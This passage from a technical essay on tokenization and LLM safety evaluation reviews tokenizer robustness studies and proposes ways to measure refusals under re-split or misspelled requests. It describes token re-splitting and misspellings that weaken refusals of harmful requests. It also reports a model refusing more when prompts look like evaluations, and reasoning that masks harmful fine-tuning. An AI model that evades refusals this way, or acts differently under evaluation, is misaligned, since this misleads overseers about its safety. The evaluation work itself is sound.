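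Reacting to a word is different from a tokenization effect. The balloon question reaches the model in its canonical split, and a model could learn to refuse at the word "stab" with any tokenizer. Comparison A could show whether the refusal depends on the token by splitting "stab" into smaller tokens and leaving the rest of the question unchanged. If the model still refuses, it is reacting to the word however it is split. If it no longer refuses, the refusal depended on the original token.

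The two effects can also combine when a misspelling or an unfamiliar split breaks up the alarming words. Geh and colleagues tested re-splitting on AdvBench, and Li, Liu and Wu tested misspellings on HarmBench, so both studies used requests full of such words. Their results may overstate how much fragmentation matters for harmful requests in plainer language, which models already refuse less often.

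## Models that differ only in their tokenizer

Comparison C uses models that were trained alike but have different tokenizers. Every model gets the same text, with no unfamiliar splits. So far researchers have used this comparison to measure accuracy and word probabilities, not refusals, but the results help show how much harm breaking up a word does by itself.

### Fourteen models, one test

Altıntaş and colleagues trained each of their fourteen models for 100,000 steps on a mix of 40% English and 15% each of Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. To give tokens shared between models the same starting embeddings, they merged all the vocabularies into one list, created one embedding for each token, and copied the embeddings for each model's vocabulary into that model.

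Their test begins with 40 easy multiple-choice questions, such as the capital of France, plus small sets of arithmetic and science questions. Native speakers translated the 40 questions and altered them in ways that real users might. They added typos, typed Turkish on an English keyboard, wrote Chinese in Latin letters, put in optional accents and swapped plain letters for decorative Unicode ones. The full test has 4,941 items. The score is the share of its accuracy that a model loses:

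loss = (accuracy on original questions − accuracy on altered ones) / accuracy on original questions

A model that falls from 80% to 60% has a loss of 25%. The table shows eight of the fourteen models, with the loss averaged over eleven categories of change.

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Text seen in training | Accuracy, original questions | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 32,000 | 216 GB | 76% | 17% |
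| ByT5 | 259 | 100 GB | 80% | 22% |
| Comma | 64,000 | 279 GB | 84% | 22% |
| XGLM | 256,008 | 477 GB | 86% | 22% |
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 264 GB | 84% | 25% |
| Llama 3.2 | 128,256 | 452 GB | 87% | 26% |
| Gemma 2 | 256,128 | 471 GB | 86% | 26% |
| Tekken | 130,000 | 437 GB | 85% | 27% |

TokenMonster, whose vocabulary comes from English text alone, lost the least accuracy. ByT5, which works on single bytes, lost slightly less than the average of 24%. But these two models also had the lowest accuracy on the original questions, so their smaller losses don't necessarily mean higher accuracy on the altered ones. With noise such as typos in English, TokenMonster's accuracy fell from 88% to about 79%, while Llama's fell further, from 100% to 85%, but remained higher.

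In other cases TokenMonster's advantage is real. Adding optional accents to Farsi text lowered accuracy from 70% to about 55% with the TokenMonster tokenizer, and from 75% to about 30% with Llama's.

The Farsi result fits poorly with the idea that fragmentation makes text fragile. TokenMonster splits Farsi into 7.74 tokens per word, and Llama's tokenizer into only 1.94. Altıntaş and colleagues found no significant correlation between measures like tokens per word and performance on their test. A typo may do less damage to text that is already in small pieces, because it changes a few of the pieces, whereas it can replace a whole-word token with several unrelated ones. Fragility may depend on how much a change to the text disrupts its usual tokens, which a fragmentation rate doesn't measure.

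Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that TokenMonster does well because it is consistent. Many tokenizers have separate tokens for "hello" with and without a space in front, while TokenMonster treats such variants alike. This explanation is plausible, but TokenMonster is only one tokenizer, and it differs from the others in several ways.

Changing a word can also cause errors when the new word isn't split into several tokens. "Week" and "weak" each have their own token, but six of the fourteen models answered incorrectly when "weak" replaced "week" in a question about the number of days in a week.

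### Changes that defeat almost every tokenizer

Decorative Unicode letters caused an average loss of 53%. ByT5 also lost 53%, even though it has no merges to disrupt. A decorative "a" is a different character with different bytes, and it rarely appears in training text. XGLM was the exception, with a loss of 11%, because its tokenizer first converts such letters to plain ones. This category accounts for XGLM's good average. Without it, XGLM's loss is about 23%, the same as Llama's.

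The models lost 60% of their accuracy on average when Chinese was written in Latin letters. Formatting changes to technical notation also caused errors. All fourteen models identified m^3 as a unit of volume, but only eight did when dollar signs marked it as a formula, and only two did when the 3 was also in braces.

### Does the amount of text explain the differences?

Altıntaş and colleagues trained the models on equal numbers of tokens, so the Gemma 2 model trained on nearly five times as much text as the ByT5 model. They did this because training on the same text would have required different numbers of steps, which also affects performance. To check whether the difference in text mattered, they retrained four models on the same text.

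| Tokenizer | Loss, equal tokens | Loss, equal text | Tokens needed for equal text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 22% | 24% | 170 billion |
| Gemma 2 | 26% | 24% | 100 billion |
| Qwen 3 | 26% | 25% | 115 billion |
| Llama 3.2 | 26% | 23% | 105 billion |

They conclude that the amount of text doesn't explain robustness. The check does show that training on 70% more tokens did not make Comma more robust. But Comma had been the most robust of the four, and it no longer led when the amount of text was equal.

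Chance could easily explain this. Three models with the Llama tokenizer and different random starting values had losses of 24%, 26% and 27%. Most of the fourteen models therefore have losses too close together to rank.

TokenMonster's lead of about five points is larger than that spread, but the equal-text check left out TokenMonster and ByT5, the two models trained on the least text. ByT5 would have needed about 4.5 times as many tokens to train on as much text as the Llama model. That much training could make its results better or worse.

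### Better training can make up for a tokenizer

Altıntaş and colleagues argue that the tokenizer matters more for robustness than a model's size or training. With the Llama tokenizer, the average loss was 26% at both 300 million and 1 billion parameters, and 22% at 7 billion.

However, they also found a loss of 11% in Qwen3-8B-Base, a released model, compared with 26% in their own Qwen 3 model, which uses the same tokenizer. That difference is larger than the range across the fourteen tokenizers. The two models differ in size, data and architecture, so the comparison doesn't show which of these reduced the loss, but a smaller loss is possible with this tokenizer.

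Model size made the most difference for noisy text, the category closest to the misspelled requests discussed earlier. As the Llama-tokenizer model grew from 300 million to 7 billion parameters, its accuracy loss on noisy English fell from 20% to 9%. If refusals follow the same pattern, ordinary typos should affect them less in larger models.

### Which features of a tokenizer matter

*TokEval* (Meister, 2026) trained 44 new tokenizers to separate features that existing tokenizers combine. Each has about 128,000 entries, and they vary in algorithm, training text and the rules that divide text before any merges. The study used each tokenizer in a separate model with 1.27 billion parameters, and did the same with two existing tokenizers for reference. The main analysis covers 29 of the new tokenizers.

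Meister looked for properties of a tokenizer that predict how good the finished model will be. The best predictor was how evenly the tokenizer uses its vocabulary, measured as

efficiency = −log₂(Σ p(t)²) / log₂ V

where p(t) is the share of all tokens in a text that are token t, and V is the size of the vocabulary. With four tokens used equally often, the sum is 0.25 and the efficiency is 1. If one token makes up 70% of the text and the others 10% each, the sum is 0.52 and the efficiency drops to 0.47. Across tokenizers, higher efficiency went with lower prediction error in the languages the models had trained on (a rank correlation of −0.80). The error was in bits per byte, a unit that allows comparison between tokenizers.

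Efficiency didn't significantly predict scores on tests of English grammar or coding. The only property that predicted the grammar scores was how the tokenizer groups digits, though it's hard to believe that this affected them. All five tokenizers built with an algorithm called UnigramLM happened to group digits the same way, and their models had some of the highest grammar scores. Leaving out one of the five made the correlation non-significant.

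Within a given language, more fragmentation went with worse predictions. A tokenizer one standard deviation higher in tokens per word had an error 0.018 bits per byte higher, about 1.5% of one model's total of 1.186. This is evidence that fragmentation slightly worsens predictions even without unfamiliar splits.

Across 215 languages, 184 of which were in neither the tokenizers' nor the models' training text, the relationship reversed, and more fragmentation went with lower error. Meister suggests that short fragments leave a model's predictions suitably uncertain in a language it wasn't trained on, while longer tokens resemble words from its training languages and lead to confident mistakes. So a high token count doesn't necessarily make a model worse at an unfamiliar language, which is another reason not to blame weak refusals in Zulu or Hmong on fragmentation alone.

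Random variation between training runs also limits these results. Meister retrained five configurations with different random seeds and found that most neighboring models in the ranking differed by less than two runs of the same configuration typically would. A prediction based on the measured properties placed Llama 3's tokenizer first among 40, but it ranked 21st. Meister recommends using the measures to rule out bad tokenizers, not to choose between good ones. The tests didn't cover instruction following or altered text, so they don't show whether the same features protect a model against typos.

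### Strings on either side of the cutoff

To measure the jump in probability at the vocabulary cutoff, Lesci and colleagues continued the merge process past that point, which gave every string a rank, and took a window of 5,000 strings around the cutoff. They then fitted

average log-probability = f(rank) + ψ × (1 if the string has its own token, otherwise 0)

where f is a straight line that captures the gradual decline in probability as strings get rarer, and ψ is the jump. In the model with 57 million parameters, the estimated log-probability was −7.72 with a token and −10.60 without one. The jump of 2.88 is the logarithm of the roughly 17-fold difference in probability described earlier.

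Training has to overcome such a gap because an untrained model starts with one. If the model gives each of V tokens a probability of 1/V, a string with its own token has a probability of 1/V, and a string of two tokens has 1/V². With 32,000 tokens, the single-token string is 32,000 times as likely. During training, the gap shrank sharply in the first 2,000 of 50,000 steps, then slowly grew again, even as the model improved. The gap was smaller at 340 million parameters than at 57 million, but hardly changed between 340 and 850 million. These models are too small to show what happens in current ones.

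This is the cleanest evidence that fragmentation has an effect of its own. Both sets of strings are correctly spelled, about equally common and in their canonical splits, so neither bad spelling nor unfamiliarity can explain the jump. However, the evidence is about how likely a model is to write a string, while refusal depends on how well the model understands a string it reads. A model could find a two-token word harder to predict but just as easy to understand.

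A developer could adapt the design by measuring the refusal rate instead of log-probability. Because few dangerous words would lie near the cutoff, the developer could train a small model to decline questions about harmless words chosen at random from both sides of the cutoff, then check whether it declines less reliably when the word has two tokens. This requires knowing which strings would have come next after the cutoff, and companies rarely publish that.

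### Replacing the tokenizer of an existing model

Some developers avoid a learned vocabulary. *A Family of LLMs Liberated from Static Vocabularies* (2026) describes how Aleph Alpha replaced the tokenizers of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B with the hierarchical design mentioned earlier, which combines the bytes of each word into one embedding. The original Llama layers process these embeddings, and a small network turns the results back into bytes. Aleph Alpha retrained the 8B version on 134 billion words, then on longer documents, before training it to follow instructions.

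This design could help separate the effects of misspelling from those of fragmentation, because a misspelled word still reaches the main layers as a single embedding unless the typo splits it, for example by adding a space. If misspelled requests weakened refusals as much in this model as in a similar one with an ordinary tokenizer, fragmentation couldn't be the main cause.

Published refusal rates for models that differ only in their tokenizer are hard to find. Aleph Alpha tuned its model on preferred answers, partly for safety, but the only result under "Safety" in the model card, *llama-3_1-8b-tfree-hat-sft*, is for Winogender, a test of gender bias. Comparing the model's refusals with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 wouldn't isolate the tokenizer's effect, because Aleph Alpha also used different training data and aimed to reduce unnecessary refusals.

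*Bolmo* (2025) offers a closer match by converting existing models with 1 and 7 billion parameters to work on bytes. Once the base model is converted, its instruction-tuned versions can be converted without further training. An evaluator could therefore compare a safety-trained model with its byte-level version, and both would have learned to refuse from the same examples. The evaluator would first check that the byte-level version still refuses the correctly spelled requests that the original refuses.

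A model that works on bytes isn't necessarily robust. In Altıntaş and colleagues' test, the smaller Bolmo model lost 23% of its accuracy on noisy English, more than any of their fourteen models, and the larger Bolmo model lost 11%. Both learn how to group bytes, so unusual text may disrupt the grouping much as it disrupts ordinary tokenization.

Altıntaş and colleagues also tried a method that calculates byte-level probabilities from an ordinary model without retraining it. It reduced the Gemma 2 model's average loss from 26% to 17%, but this apparent gain in robustness came with a drop in accuracy on the original questions from 86% to 65%.

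### An experiment on refusals

The fourteen models are public, so the missing experiment doesn't require pretraining them again. An experimenter would give several of them the same instruction tuning and safety examples, then send each the same harmful requests, spelled correctly and misspelled. One of Altıntaş and colleagues' examples shows why this would be informative.

| Tokenizer | "doctor" | "doctro" | Tokens added |
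|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | doctor | do + ct + ro | 2 |
| GPT-4o | doctor | doct + ro | 1 |
| Comma | do + ctor | doc + tro | 0 |
| ByT5 | six letters | six letters | 0 |

The same typo can add more tokens with one tokenizer than with another. Suppose the same misspellings of key words lowered refusals from 90% to 80% in the Comma model and from 90% to 65% in the Llama model. The extra 15-point drop would have to come from the tokenizers or from chance differences in training.

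To test whether fragmentation caused the gap between the two models, the experimenter could sort the typos by how many tokens they add in each model. If it did, the gap should be large for typos that add tokens only in the Llama model, and close to zero for typos that add equally many in both. If the gap were the same for every typo, some other difference between the tokenizers would be a more likely cause.

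Each model would need to be safety-trained several times with different random seeds, because gaps of a few points can arise by chance. Harmless questions with the same misspelled words would show whether a model had stopped refusing or no longer understood the words. The comparison should also include versions trained on equal amounts of text, especially for ByT5 and TokenMonster. These versions would need new pretraining.

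The models are also small, which limits the experiment. They did little better than guessing on harder reading tests in several languages, so the experiment should start in English and score whether a model refuses, not how useful its answer is. Repeating it with the 7-billion-parameter model that uses the Llama tokenizer would show whether a larger model loses fewer refusals, just as it lost less accuracy.

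## How to control for tokenization in a safety evaluation

A typical safety evaluation sends harmful requests to a model and reports the share it refuses. An evaluator can add checks for whether the result depends on how the tokenizer split the text. Most of these checks need access to the model's tokens, so they suit developers and people who test open-weight models.

### Record what the model received

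The evaluator should save the model and tokenizer versions, the chat template, and the exact token IDs of every prompt and answer. The text alone isn't enough, because tokenizing it again may produce different tokens.

*How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (2026) compares the tokens in models' answers with the canonical tokenization of the same text. Mismatches were unusually common for Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K's math problems, affecting 4.1% of answers without a chat template and 5.2% with one.

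Conversations with several turns carry a larger risk. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) explains that a common type of chat interface rebuilds the whole prompt from text at every turn. If the name of a control marker has leaked into an earlier answer, it re-enters the prompt as ordinary characters instead of one special token. LMSYS (2026) points out that chat templates also trim spaces and rearrange text, so a message's tokens can depend on when the software formats it. Re-applying the template left the text itself unchanged in only two of six cases built to test this.

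The remedy is to save the tokens at every turn. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* describes "return_token_ids", a setting that makes vLLM, a popular server for open models, return the exact token IDs along with the text.

The tokenizer itself needs checking before any test begins. Meister's TokEval library runs sixteen automatic checks, including one for whether decoding restores the original text and one for whether the tokenizer can produce every entry in its vocabulary. If decoding changes the text, an experiment meant to vary only how the text is split into tokens will also vary the text itself.

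### Screen the requests for glitch tokens

A request that depends on a glitch token doesn't test what its author intended. To find these tokens, the evaluator can ask the model to repeat each token that appears in the requests. A set of 500 requests contains at most a few thousand different tokens, so this is faster than searching the whole vocabulary, which can take days. A person should review the failures, since a model may refuse to repeat a slur even when it can process the token normally.

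When comparing two models, evaluators should remove any item that fails the screening for either one, so that both are tested on the same items. Reporting the results with and without the removed items shows whether the screening changed the conclusion.

### Draw the re-splits before seeing any answers

The evaluator should choose several alternative tokenizations of each request at random before testing the model. Choosing them after seeing the results, or keeping only the ones that work, would instead measure what a determined attacker could achieve.

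The recurrence that counts a text's splits can also draw them. Starting from the end of the text, the program picks the last token t with probability

N(i − length of t) / N(i)

and then repeats the step on what remains. With the toy vocabulary, "unhug" has N(5) = 6 splits. Its last token can be "g", "ug" or "hug", and each leaves a beginning that has two splits, so each gets a probability of 2/6. In the end all six splits are equally likely. Geh and colleagues and Ghosh and Jyothi draw their splits in an equivalent way.

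Most splits drawn like this have many more tokens than the canonical one. Some of the re-splits should therefore have a token count within about 5% of the canonical count, as in Ghosh and Jyothi's test of 27 languages, so that the evaluator can separate the effect of moving token boundaries from the effect of using more, smaller tokens. To draw these length-matched splits, the program counts splits by their number of tokens. If N(i, k) is the number of ways to split the first i characters into k tokens, then N(i, k) is the sum of N(i − length of t, k − 1) over the tokens t that end at position i. "Unhug" has one split into two tokens, two into three, two into four and one into five. The two-token split is the canonical one, so this word has no length-matched alternative, but a whole English request usually has a great many.

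The system prompt and the special tokens should stay as they are, as in Ghosh and Jyothi's test, which used five random seeds.

Sending every canonical request twice also helps, because models answer differently from one run to the next. The difference between the two canonical runs shows how much change to expect when the tokenization stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) calls this a null test and uses it to check whether fine-tuning has altered a model's behavior. Lowering the temperature to remove the variation is a poor substitute. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that this can increase the differences between questions or bias the average score, so the evaluator should keep the temperature that people will use.

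### Check that the meaning survives

A model that can't read a re-split request may give a useless answer, which some judges count as safe. To detect this, the evaluator needs harmless requests on the same subjects, split in the same way. For a request about making a poison, the harmless request could be a question about how hospitals treat poisoning. The evaluator then scores whether the model answered and whether the answer was correct.

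| Harmful requests, after re-splitting | Harmless requests, after re-splitting | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer refusals | Correct answers | Refusals depend on the split |
| Fewer refusals | Confused answers | The model no longer recognizes the subject |
| As many refusals | Correct answers | Refusals carry over to other splits |
| As many or more refusals | Refusals | The model refuses unfamiliar text in general |

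The last row shows why harmless requests should be re-split too, and Conv-Benign provides misspelled harmless requests for the same purpose. Without the harmless set, a model that refuses anything odd would look like the safest in the test.

Harmless partners show whether the model understands the subject, but not whether it understood a particular request. To test that, the evaluator can show the model the re-split request in a separate conversation, along with four short summaries in canonical tokenization, and ask which one matches. The model can answer without producing anything harmful. If it declines to answer, the check doesn't show whether it understood the request.

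### Set limits by content and score whole answers

A token limit allows less text in some languages than in others. A character limit makes answer lengths comparable within one language, but not between languages, because a Chinese translation usually has far fewer characters than the English original. When an evaluation compares languages, it is better to let the model finish its answer under a generous limit and report how many answers reached it.

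With reasoning models, the limit should apply only to the answer, not to the reasoning before it. The evaluator should also run the test with reasoning on and off. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, its answers looked the same as if it had been trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its behavior got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Reasoning might also hide the effect of a re-split, though nobody seems to have tested this. A model that restates the request in its own words will mostly use canonical tokens.

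The judge should read the whole answer without being told which split produced it. It should score willingness and usefulness separately, because re-splitting can affect them in opposite directions. Kaplan argues that a judge's mistakes matter less in a comparison, since the same mistakes occur on both sides and cancel. That holds only if the two sets of answers look alike. If re-splitting makes the answers more garbled, the judge may make more mistakes on that side, so a person should check a sample from each.

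### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Models A and B each receive 500 harmful requests, once in canonical form and once in each of eight re-splits, and give one answer to each version. The table shows how often they refuse.

| | Canonical | Re-split |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 96% | 90% |
| Model B | 94% | 93% |

Model A leads by two points on canonical requests and trails by three on re-split ones. The evaluator has to check the results on individual requests to find out whether chance could explain this reversal.

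| Number of requests | A, canonical | B, canonical | A refuses, of 8 re-splits | B refuses, of 8 re-splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 420 | refuses | refuses | 8 | 8 |
| 30 | refuses | refuses | 2 | 8 |
| 10 | answers | refuses | 2 | 8 |
| 10 | refuses | refuses | 8 | 2 |
| 10 | refuses | answers | 8 | 2 |
| 10 | refuses | answers | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | answers | answers | 0 | 0 |

For each request, let d be A's refusal rate minus B's. If A refuses two of the eight re-splits and B refuses all eight, d = 0.25 − 1 = −0.75. The mean of d over all requests is the difference between the models, and its standard error is

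SE = √( Σ(d − mean of d)² / (n(n − 1)) )

where n is the number of requests, 500, and not the number of answers. The 95% interval is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

| A minus B | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | +2 points | −0.1 to +4.1 |
| Re-split | −3 points | −5.3 to −0.7 |
| Change from canonical to re-split | −5 points | −7.2 to −2.8 |

The reversal is less certain than it looked, because A's lead on canonical requests could just barely be due to chance. The firmest result is in the last row, where A loses five points more than B from re-splitting, and the interval for that difference is well away from zero.

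An evaluator who ignored the grouping would treat the re-split results as 4,000 independent answers from each model. The standard error would be √(0.90 × 0.10/4,000 + 0.93 × 0.07/4,000), or about 0.6 points, and the interval would run from −4.2 to −1.8, roughly half the proper width. Both intervals exclude zero here, but if B's lead had been two points with a similar spread, only the narrow one would.

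The narrow interval is wrong because eight re-splits of a request share its subject and wording. Ten more requests would reveal much more about a model than ten more splits of a request it always answers. The standard error grows by a factor of about

√(1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of answers per request and r is the correlation between answers to the same request. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found a median correlation of 0.744 when models attempted each coding problem five times, which gives a factor of 2. With eight answers and the same correlation, the factor would be 2.5. Miller measured a factor of 3 on a reading test that asks many questions about each passage.

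Pairing the two models' results, by contrast, lowers the standard error. Both models fail on some requests, and subtracting one model's result from the other's removes that shared difficulty. In the example, pairing lowers the grouped standard error from 1.6 points to 1.2. Results have to be paired by request, not by split, because two models with different vocabularies can't receive the same splits.

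Kaplan's study, a close precedent for this analysis, uses six paraphrases of each question and treats the question as the independent unit. When it finds no change, it reports how large a change it could have missed, which is more informative than "no significant difference". A re-splitting test should do the same.

Near-duplicate requests, such as those in AdvBench, belong in the same group. Grouped standard errors are too small when there are few groups, as *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes, and using hundreds of splits doesn't fix this in a test with only 20 requests.

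Some evaluators may prefer a stricter measure, the share of requests that a model refuses in all eight re-splits. In the example, it is 88% for A and 92% for B. This share can fall but not rise as evaluators add splits, so it means little unless the report gives the number of splits.

### Comparing languages

A comparison between languages should use parallel items, the same requests in every language, so that a gap can't come from one language having more obvious requests. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) warns that machine translation leaves errors that add noise, and that some content doesn't suit another culture even when translated faithfully. Professional translators can fix the errors, but a request about a local scam or a particular law may still have no real equivalent.

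All translations of a request form one group when the standard error is calculated. On MGSM, a set of 250 math problems in ten languages, Miller found that this grouping raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

The evaluator can measure fragmentation by counting tokens per translated line rather than per word, as Meister recommends for parallel text. This avoids having to decide what counts as a word in Thai or Chinese.

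The evaluator may then want to know how much of a gap fragmentation explains. The usual method is a regression such as

log-odds of a refusal = a + b × (1 if the request is in language X, 0 if in English) + c × (tokens per line)

Without the last term, b measures the total gap between the languages. Adding the term makes b measure the gap between requests with the same number of tokens.

Suppose a model refuses 95% of the requests in English and 75% in language X, and adjusting for fragmentation reduces the gap from 20 points to 12. Fragmentation is a mediator here, meaning that the choice of language affects the answer partly through it, and the adjustment removes that part of the effect. The adjusted gap is useful for a developer who wants to know whether a new tokenizer might help. It is the wrong number for a claim about how safe the model is in X, because people who write in X can't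 have their requests split into as few tokens as English and still face the 20-point gap.

The adjustment also doesn't prove that fragmentation causes the other 8 points, because the c term can absorb some of the effect of scarce training text. The regression could include each language's share of web text, but then the effective sample size is the number of languages, and twenty is small. If almost every request in X has more tokens than any request in English, the estimate at equal lengths is only an extrapolation.

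An evaluator should therefore report the total gap first, and the adjusted gap as a clue to its cause.

### Bits per byte

Some tests compare the probabilities that models assign to a given text, such as a safe or harmful answer, instead of having the models write one. The average log-probability per token is misleading when the models' tokenizers differ. Suppose two models both assign a 20-byte sentence a probability of 2^−20. One splits it into 4 tokens at 5 bits each, and the other into 10 tokens at 2 bits each. The second model has a better average, though both assign the sentence the same probability.

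Dividing by the number of bytes, B, fixes this:

bits per byte = −(1/B) × Σ log₂ p(token | earlier tokens)

Both models now score 1. Many researchers call this measure independent of the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, show that it isn't entirely. An untrained model that gives each of its V tokens the same probability scores

bits per byte = (tokens per byte) × log₂ V

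A larger vocabulary reduces the first factor and raises the second, but the two changes don't cancel. On English web text, the score is best at a vocabulary of about 24,000. None of these models has learned anything, but the tokenizer has learned which strings are common and gives them their own tokens.

Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no measure can have all three desirable properties: only the true probabilities get the best score, two models with the same predictions score the same, and untrained models tie. Bits per byte has the first two. Subtracting each model's untrained score makes untrained models tie, but two models with the same predictions can then score differently. The adjusted score also measures something different, which is how far a model has moved from its starting point.

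For safety, their analysis of multiple-choice tests is more useful. They separate the cost of producing any of the listed answers from the cost of choosing the right one. Across 49 trained models, changing the tokenizer mostly affected the first cost, which has no influence on accuracy. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model prefers a safe answer to a harmful one should therefore compare the two within the model:

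preference = p(safe) / (p(safe) + p(harmful))

This removes the penalty that the two answers share but not differences in their length or wording, so the answers should be as similar as possible.

Bits per byte is a misleading way to compare languages. The short sentence about cold water takes 18 bytes in English and 35 in Hindi. If a model needs 36 bits for either version, it scores 2.0 in English and 1.03 in Hindi, so it seems about twice as good at Hindi. *Apples to Apples?* tested this with models trained separately on parallel text in ten languages. Languages that took more bytes had lower bits per byte, with a rank correlation of −0.94. The total number of bits for each parallel sentence had no significant correlation with length, so it is the better measure. The study's ranking of English and German became stable at around 500 sentences.

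### Summing over tokenizations

Even bits per byte normally counts only the canonical tokenization. A model gives some probability to every other split, so the probability of a text x is really a sum over all its tokenizations v:

P(x) = Σ over v of [ p(v₁) × p(v₂ | v₁) × p(v₃ | v₁, v₂) × … ]

For "hug" in the toy vocabulary this has three terms, for hug, h + ug and h + u + g.

The recurrence makes it easy to count splits because the number of ways to finish a text doesn't depend on how the beginning was split. Adding up the splits' probabilities is not easy, because the probabilities a language model assigns to the rest of the text do depend on that split, so the program can't combine different beginnings.

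*Where is the signal in tokenization space?* proves that the problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. The proof builds a text from repeated blocks "abc", each of which can be split as a + bc or ab + c. One split stands for "true" and the other for "false", so a tokenization of the text sets every variable in the formula. The model in the proof gives higher probabilities to tokenizations that satisfy the formula, so the number of solutions can be calculated from the exact sum. No efficient method for counting them is known, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

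Researchers can estimate the sum by drawing K tokenizations v from a convenient distribution q and averaging p(v)/q(v). Dividing by q(v) corrects for q drawing some tokenizations more often than others.

Researchers disagree about whether summing a text's probability over its possible tokenizations is worth the trouble. Cao and Rimell (2021) argue in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations* that it is, because scoring a single tokenization penalizes the model for the tokenizer's mistakes. Summing improved their English model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by up to 1.9%, on scientific abstracts, and their German model's by up to 0.9%. Both models were trained on news, where the gains were much smaller.

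*Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-2 and BLOOM and found that marginalizing over tokenizations, rather than scoring only the default one, changed log-likelihood by less than 0.5% in most cases. The difference reached 1 to 2% for tweets, Basque and Urdu, and for transcribed speech with GPT-2 but not BLOOM.

The two studies' results are closer than they appear because they are on different scales. Cao and Rimell report perplexity, which is an exponential of the log-probability that Chirkova and colleagues measured. Cao and Rimell's largest improvement, from 179.2 to 175.9, is only about 0.4% on the logarithmic scale.

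A small percentage difference in log probability can be a large factor in probability. GPT-2's gap on Wikipedia was 0.005 bits per character, which adds up to 5 bits over 1,000 characters, so the probability summed over all tokenizations is 32 times the canonical probability. This matters when someone needs the absolute probability of a long text, but hardly matters for the opening words of a refusal.

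*Where is the signal in tokenization space?* reports that giving some weight to non-canonical tokenizations raised Llama 2's accuracy on one question set from 30.8% to 34.0%, even though the canonical tokenization held nearly all the probability. Most of the other gains were one percentage point or less, and one model's accuracy fell on one set.

The probability of the canonical tokenization is usually good enough for a safety evaluation. An evaluator who compares probabilities in Basque, or in text that resembles tweets, could check this by estimating the sum over all tokenizations for a sample of items. Tests in which the model writes its answer don't need the sum.

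### When the interface accepts only text

Most evaluators of closed models can't choose how the tokenizer splits a request, and often can't see the result. According to Microsoft's documentation for its Agent-lightning software, OpenAI's public API returns log-probabilities and token counts but not token IDs.

An evaluator can still use token counts to estimate how much the tokenizer fragments each language in the test. The evaluator sends a nearly empty message to estimate how many tokens the template adds, then subtracts this from the count for each request. If the count for the same text changes from one month to the next, that is a sign that the company has altered the tokenizer, the template or a hidden system message.

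If the company publishes its tokenizer, the evaluator can also see the canonical split of each request and design text changes around it. For example, comparing typos that add tokens with typos that don't gives a hint about fragmentation. This is still comparison B, because the spelling changes in both cases. A report on a text-only model shouldn't call such a result the effect of tokenization.

The company has full access and could run the re-splits and publish the results. An outside evaluator can ask it to do so, or to provide a temporary interface that accepts token IDs.

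### Do re-splits matter if users never send them?

One objection to this procedure is that a deployed chat service tokenizes every message canonically. In the worked example, someone choosing between A and B for such a service should look at the canonical column, where A did slightly better. B's advantage appears only on inputs the service will never receive from its users.

This objection is right about everyday risk, and the canonical refusal rate should stay the main result. Presenting 90% as the rate at which model A refuses harmful requests would be misleading. Re-split scores measure robustness, or how much the refusals depend on how the text is split.

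Robustness matters more for open-weight models, which can receive any tokens, and for models whose developers prune or replace the tokenizer after training.

A weaker argument is that a model whose refusals survive re-splitting will also handle typos and other unfamiliar text better. This is plausible because models treat re-split and misspelled words similarly, but no study has shown that one kind of robustness predicts the other for refusals. Until one does, evaluators who are worried about typos should test for them directly.

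A test of a few hundred requests costs little to run on an open model, even though eight re-splits make it nine times as large and the harmless set doubles it again. If money is short, using only three or four re-splits is better than cutting the number of requests.

### What current tools do

Existing software covers parts of the procedure. vLLM can return token IDs, and TokEval checks the tokenizer. Miller notes that Inspect, a framework for running evaluations, calculates standard errors correctly for independent questions. *evalci* (2026) describes a library for paired and grouped comparisons. It was written partly because general statistics packages don't read the output of lm-evaluation-harness or HELM, two common programs for running benchmarks.

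Re-splitting is the main gap in existing tools. Ghosh and Jyothi used lm-evaluation-harness and had to write their own extension to change the splits. An evaluator who wants to measure refusals this way would need a similar extension, plus a judge, a set of harmless prompts and the grouped analysis.

The statistical part has already been used to study refusals. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) sent a model paired versions of 20 items, some framed as an evaluation and some neutral, and grouped the answers by item. The instruction-tuned model refused about 12 points more often when the prompt looked like an evaluation. Replacing the two framings with two token splits would give the comparison described here, though 20 items are too few for a precise result.

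System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, often include refusal rates, sometimes in several languages. It is hard to find cards that also give refusal rates when the same prompts are split into different tokens, or that list how many tokens each language needs. A company could easily add both, since it already has the tokens.
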